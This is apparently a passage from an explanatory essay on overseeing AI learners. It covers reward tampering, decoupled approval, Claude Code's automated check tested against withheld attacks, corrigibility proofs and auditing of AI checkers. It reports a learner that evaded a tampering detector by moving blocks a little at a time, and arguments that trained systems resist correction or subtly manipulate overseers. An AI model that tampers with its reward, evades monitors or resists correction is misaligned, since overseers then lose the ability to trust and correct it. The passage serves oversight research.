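*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) shows how fast an evaluator can lose its value. In one experiment, a learner controlled a figure that collected apples in a simulated 3D world. The world stored the learner's reward as the distance between two blocks, so the figure could tamper with the reward by pushing them. The researchers trained a network to detect this tampering, and when they tested it on a separate learner, it caught every episode in which tampering occurred. They then used the detector to penalise a new learner during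 training. That learner tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without setting off the detector. It had learned to evade detection by moving the two blocks alternately, a little at a time.

Anthropic tested its improvements to the automated check in Claude Code partly on attacks it had not seen. Apollo Research shared one set of successful attacks and withheld another. After Anthropic strengthened the check against the shared attacks, the check also caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, while missing about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the withheld set is more convincing because Anthropic could not have tuned the check to those attacks.

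Repeated use also makes a hidden test less reliable. Suppose a developer scores 20 equally good versions of a model on 300 hidden cases and ships the winner. If each version would pass 90% of such cases in the long run, the winner will score about 93% by luck. Selecting versions by their scores is a slow form of training on the test, so someone has to keep writing new cases. The hidden judges must also see more than the training judges do, because a second receptionist with the same blind spots would approve the same bad replies.

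Normally a learner acts, and the overseer scores that action. If the action also affects how she gives scores, the learner can get higher scores by influencing her. In decoupled approval, the remedy Uesato and colleagues propose, the learner draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to score the other, and training adjusts only the probability of the scored action.

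Suppose the assistant can send a plain reply, which deserves a score of 0.8, or a reply that also compliments the receptionist, which deserves 0.5 but puts her in such a good mood that she adds 1 to whatever she scores next. With ordinary feedback, the plain reply gets 0.8 and the compliment gets 1.5, so the assistant learns to compliment her. With decoupled feedback, her good mood is equally likely to raise either reply's score. If the assistant sends compliments half the time, the plain reply averages 1.3 and the compliment 1.0, so the plain reply still scores 0.3 higher. In general, if an action shifts all scores by the same amount, the shift cancels out of the average update.

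In the apple-collecting task, this worked well:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the learner couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Replacing reward with approval produced most of the improvement. The approval score already reflected an action's long-term effects, so the learner had no reason to plan ahead or look for chances to tamper. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. However, the approval came from a network trained on the true reward, and the learners took roughly 100 million steps, too many for any group of people to judge.

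The method also fails in the case that matters most for language models. Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering raises all scores equally, but they recognise that this assumption is often too strong. It doesn't hold for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own scores. A confident wrong answer about medicines is one such action, because the receptionist approves it whenever she reads it, whether or not the assistant has sent it. Decoupling can't correct her mistaken judgment because it only protects the channel through which she gives it.

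### Leaving room for change

A learner that gives all its labels equal weight eventually stops responding to new ones. One remedy is to reduce the weight of old labels. If each new label cuts the weight of all earlier ones by 1%, the total weight never exceeds that of 100 fresh labels. In the example of estimating a single number, the next label would then carry about 0.007 bits, however many labels the learner had seen.

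Discounting all labels at the same rate also makes rare lessons count for too little. Suppose the pharmacist corrected the assistant once about mixing two drugs, and 500 labels about appointments followed. Her correction would now have less than 1% of its original weight, although mixing the drugs is just as dangerous. A developer should therefore discount labels separately within each subject, and store a standing rule as a rule instead of a label. Frozen references can show whether the standard for acceptable replies has changed. If it has, the developer can adjust old labels and keep them.

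Discounting can't help a learner whose model can't represent what people care about, but its developer can reserve some probability for the model missing something. Suppose an assistant starts with a 1% probability that something is missing, then receives three rejections that each had a 1% probability under its current model but 50% if something is missing. The odds that something is missing go from 99 to 1 against to more than 1,000 to 1 in favour. The assistant still doesn't know what is missing, but it has good reason to stop and ask. This approach also causes false alarms, because a careless overseer can produce equally surprising rejections.

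### Deference as a commitment

Uncertainty gives a learner a reason to defer only while it expects to learn something from the overseer. Some researchers therefore make deference a goal in its own right. A system is "corrigible" if it is willing to accept correction. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi gives a system five goals in strict order of priority: wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The goals' weights are far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the goals above it.

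Leaving aside the middle three goals, suppose waiting scores +1, acting alone scores −1, and this goal has a weight of 100. Waiting is then worth 200 points more than acting alone. If a reply can gain or lose at most 10 points, it can't make up that difference, so the assistant waits even if it is certain the reply is good. Nayebi proves that in a single round the system always waits, whatever each side knows and even if the overseer makes mistakes. This removes the odd effect Garber and colleagues found, in which a better-informed overseer could make the learner defer less.

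Nayebi also proves that waiting doesn't guarantee a good outcome. To show that people benefit, he has to assume a vigilant overseer who stops every action that looks worse than shutting down. Anthropic's testers fell far short of that standard. The design could even make overseers less vigilant, because a system that waits before every action produces a stream of harmless requests that wears down their attention. A developer could limit the rule to risky actions, but then something has to decide which actions are risky.

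The guarantee weakens over longer tasks. Nayebi's theorem for multi-step tasks requires each safety margin to exceed anything the system could gain later. Given how he defines the margins, this is possible only if the system values a reward one step ahead at less than a ninth of an immediate one. The bound on the chance of failure then grows more than ninefold with each step, so it offers little assurance about an agent that works for hours. The guarantee also depends on the system learning the goals accurately. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified system will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

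Other designs are also meant to work without relying on the system's uncertainty. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) adds a safety layer to a system that otherwise maximises its own goals, and proves that the layer works in a large class of environments without hostile forces. The system also has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. Holtman warns that something in a hostile environment may be strong enough to break it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for agents that have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown.

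*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* disputes that a capable system would stay open to correction. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can change it, so training a system to achieve things also rewards it for resisting correction. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, accepts much of this diagnosis. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he proposes making deference to human control the system's only goal, so that no other goal can conflict with it. Writing as Raelifin, he adds that obedience alone is not enough, because an obedient system might subtly manipulate the people who give the orders. *The Veto Variable* attributes to Christiano the more hopeful argument that rewarding deference in training could plausibly make it stable.

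*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a system must represent uncertainty in order to defer to people, but it also uses a strict order of priorities to solve the shutdown problem. The two approaches can work together because priorities can make the system wait even when it sees no point in waiting, while uncertainty can help it choose what to ask.

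Developers already use a version of the separate commitment. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct its values and behaviour. No theorem guarantees that a model will follow a written instruction, so checking whether it does so under pressure requires tests that the model doesn't recognise as tests.

### What to automate

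Software should take over checks that are frequent, quick and possible to specify in advance, as Anthropic's Claude Code does with its automated check. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, and Claude can't make progress, approval returns to the user, who then sees a few disputed cases instead of hundreds of harmless ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

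Automated checkers can also become less thorough if someone tells them to expect few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) asked an AI reviewer to check financial summaries drafted by another AI system. When the researchers told it that 3% of the drafts contained errors, although the true figure was 30%, it looked up 7.2 fewer figures per draft and let errors through in 22.5% of cases, compared with none in the comparison condition. Developers who tell a checker that last month's error rate was low may therefore make it worse at catching errors.

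People therefore have to test the checker, and planting cases is much more efficient than auditing at random. If 1 in 1,000 commands is dangerous and the check misses 11% of those, an auditor would have to examine about 100,000 random commands to find 11 misses. With 100 planted dangerous commands, the auditor could estimate the miss rate to within about 6 percentage points. But only random audits can find a kind of harm that nobody thought to plant.

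People also have to decide what the checker should enforce. Anthropic's check has rules about which information is confidential and where it may go, but the code alone doesn't show which partners a company trusts. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* found a similar division in peer review, where AI reviewers listed concrete technical faults and people concentrated on novelty and the paper as a whole.

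At the clinic, software could check that every reply about painkillers includes a question about other medicines. The pharmacist would write that rule, approve any advice to change a prescription before it goes out, and spend an hour a week auditing other replies chosen at random. If each audit takes ten minutes, 300 would take her 50 hours, so the clinic would get a 1% bound about once a year, provided nobody changes the assistant in the meantime.
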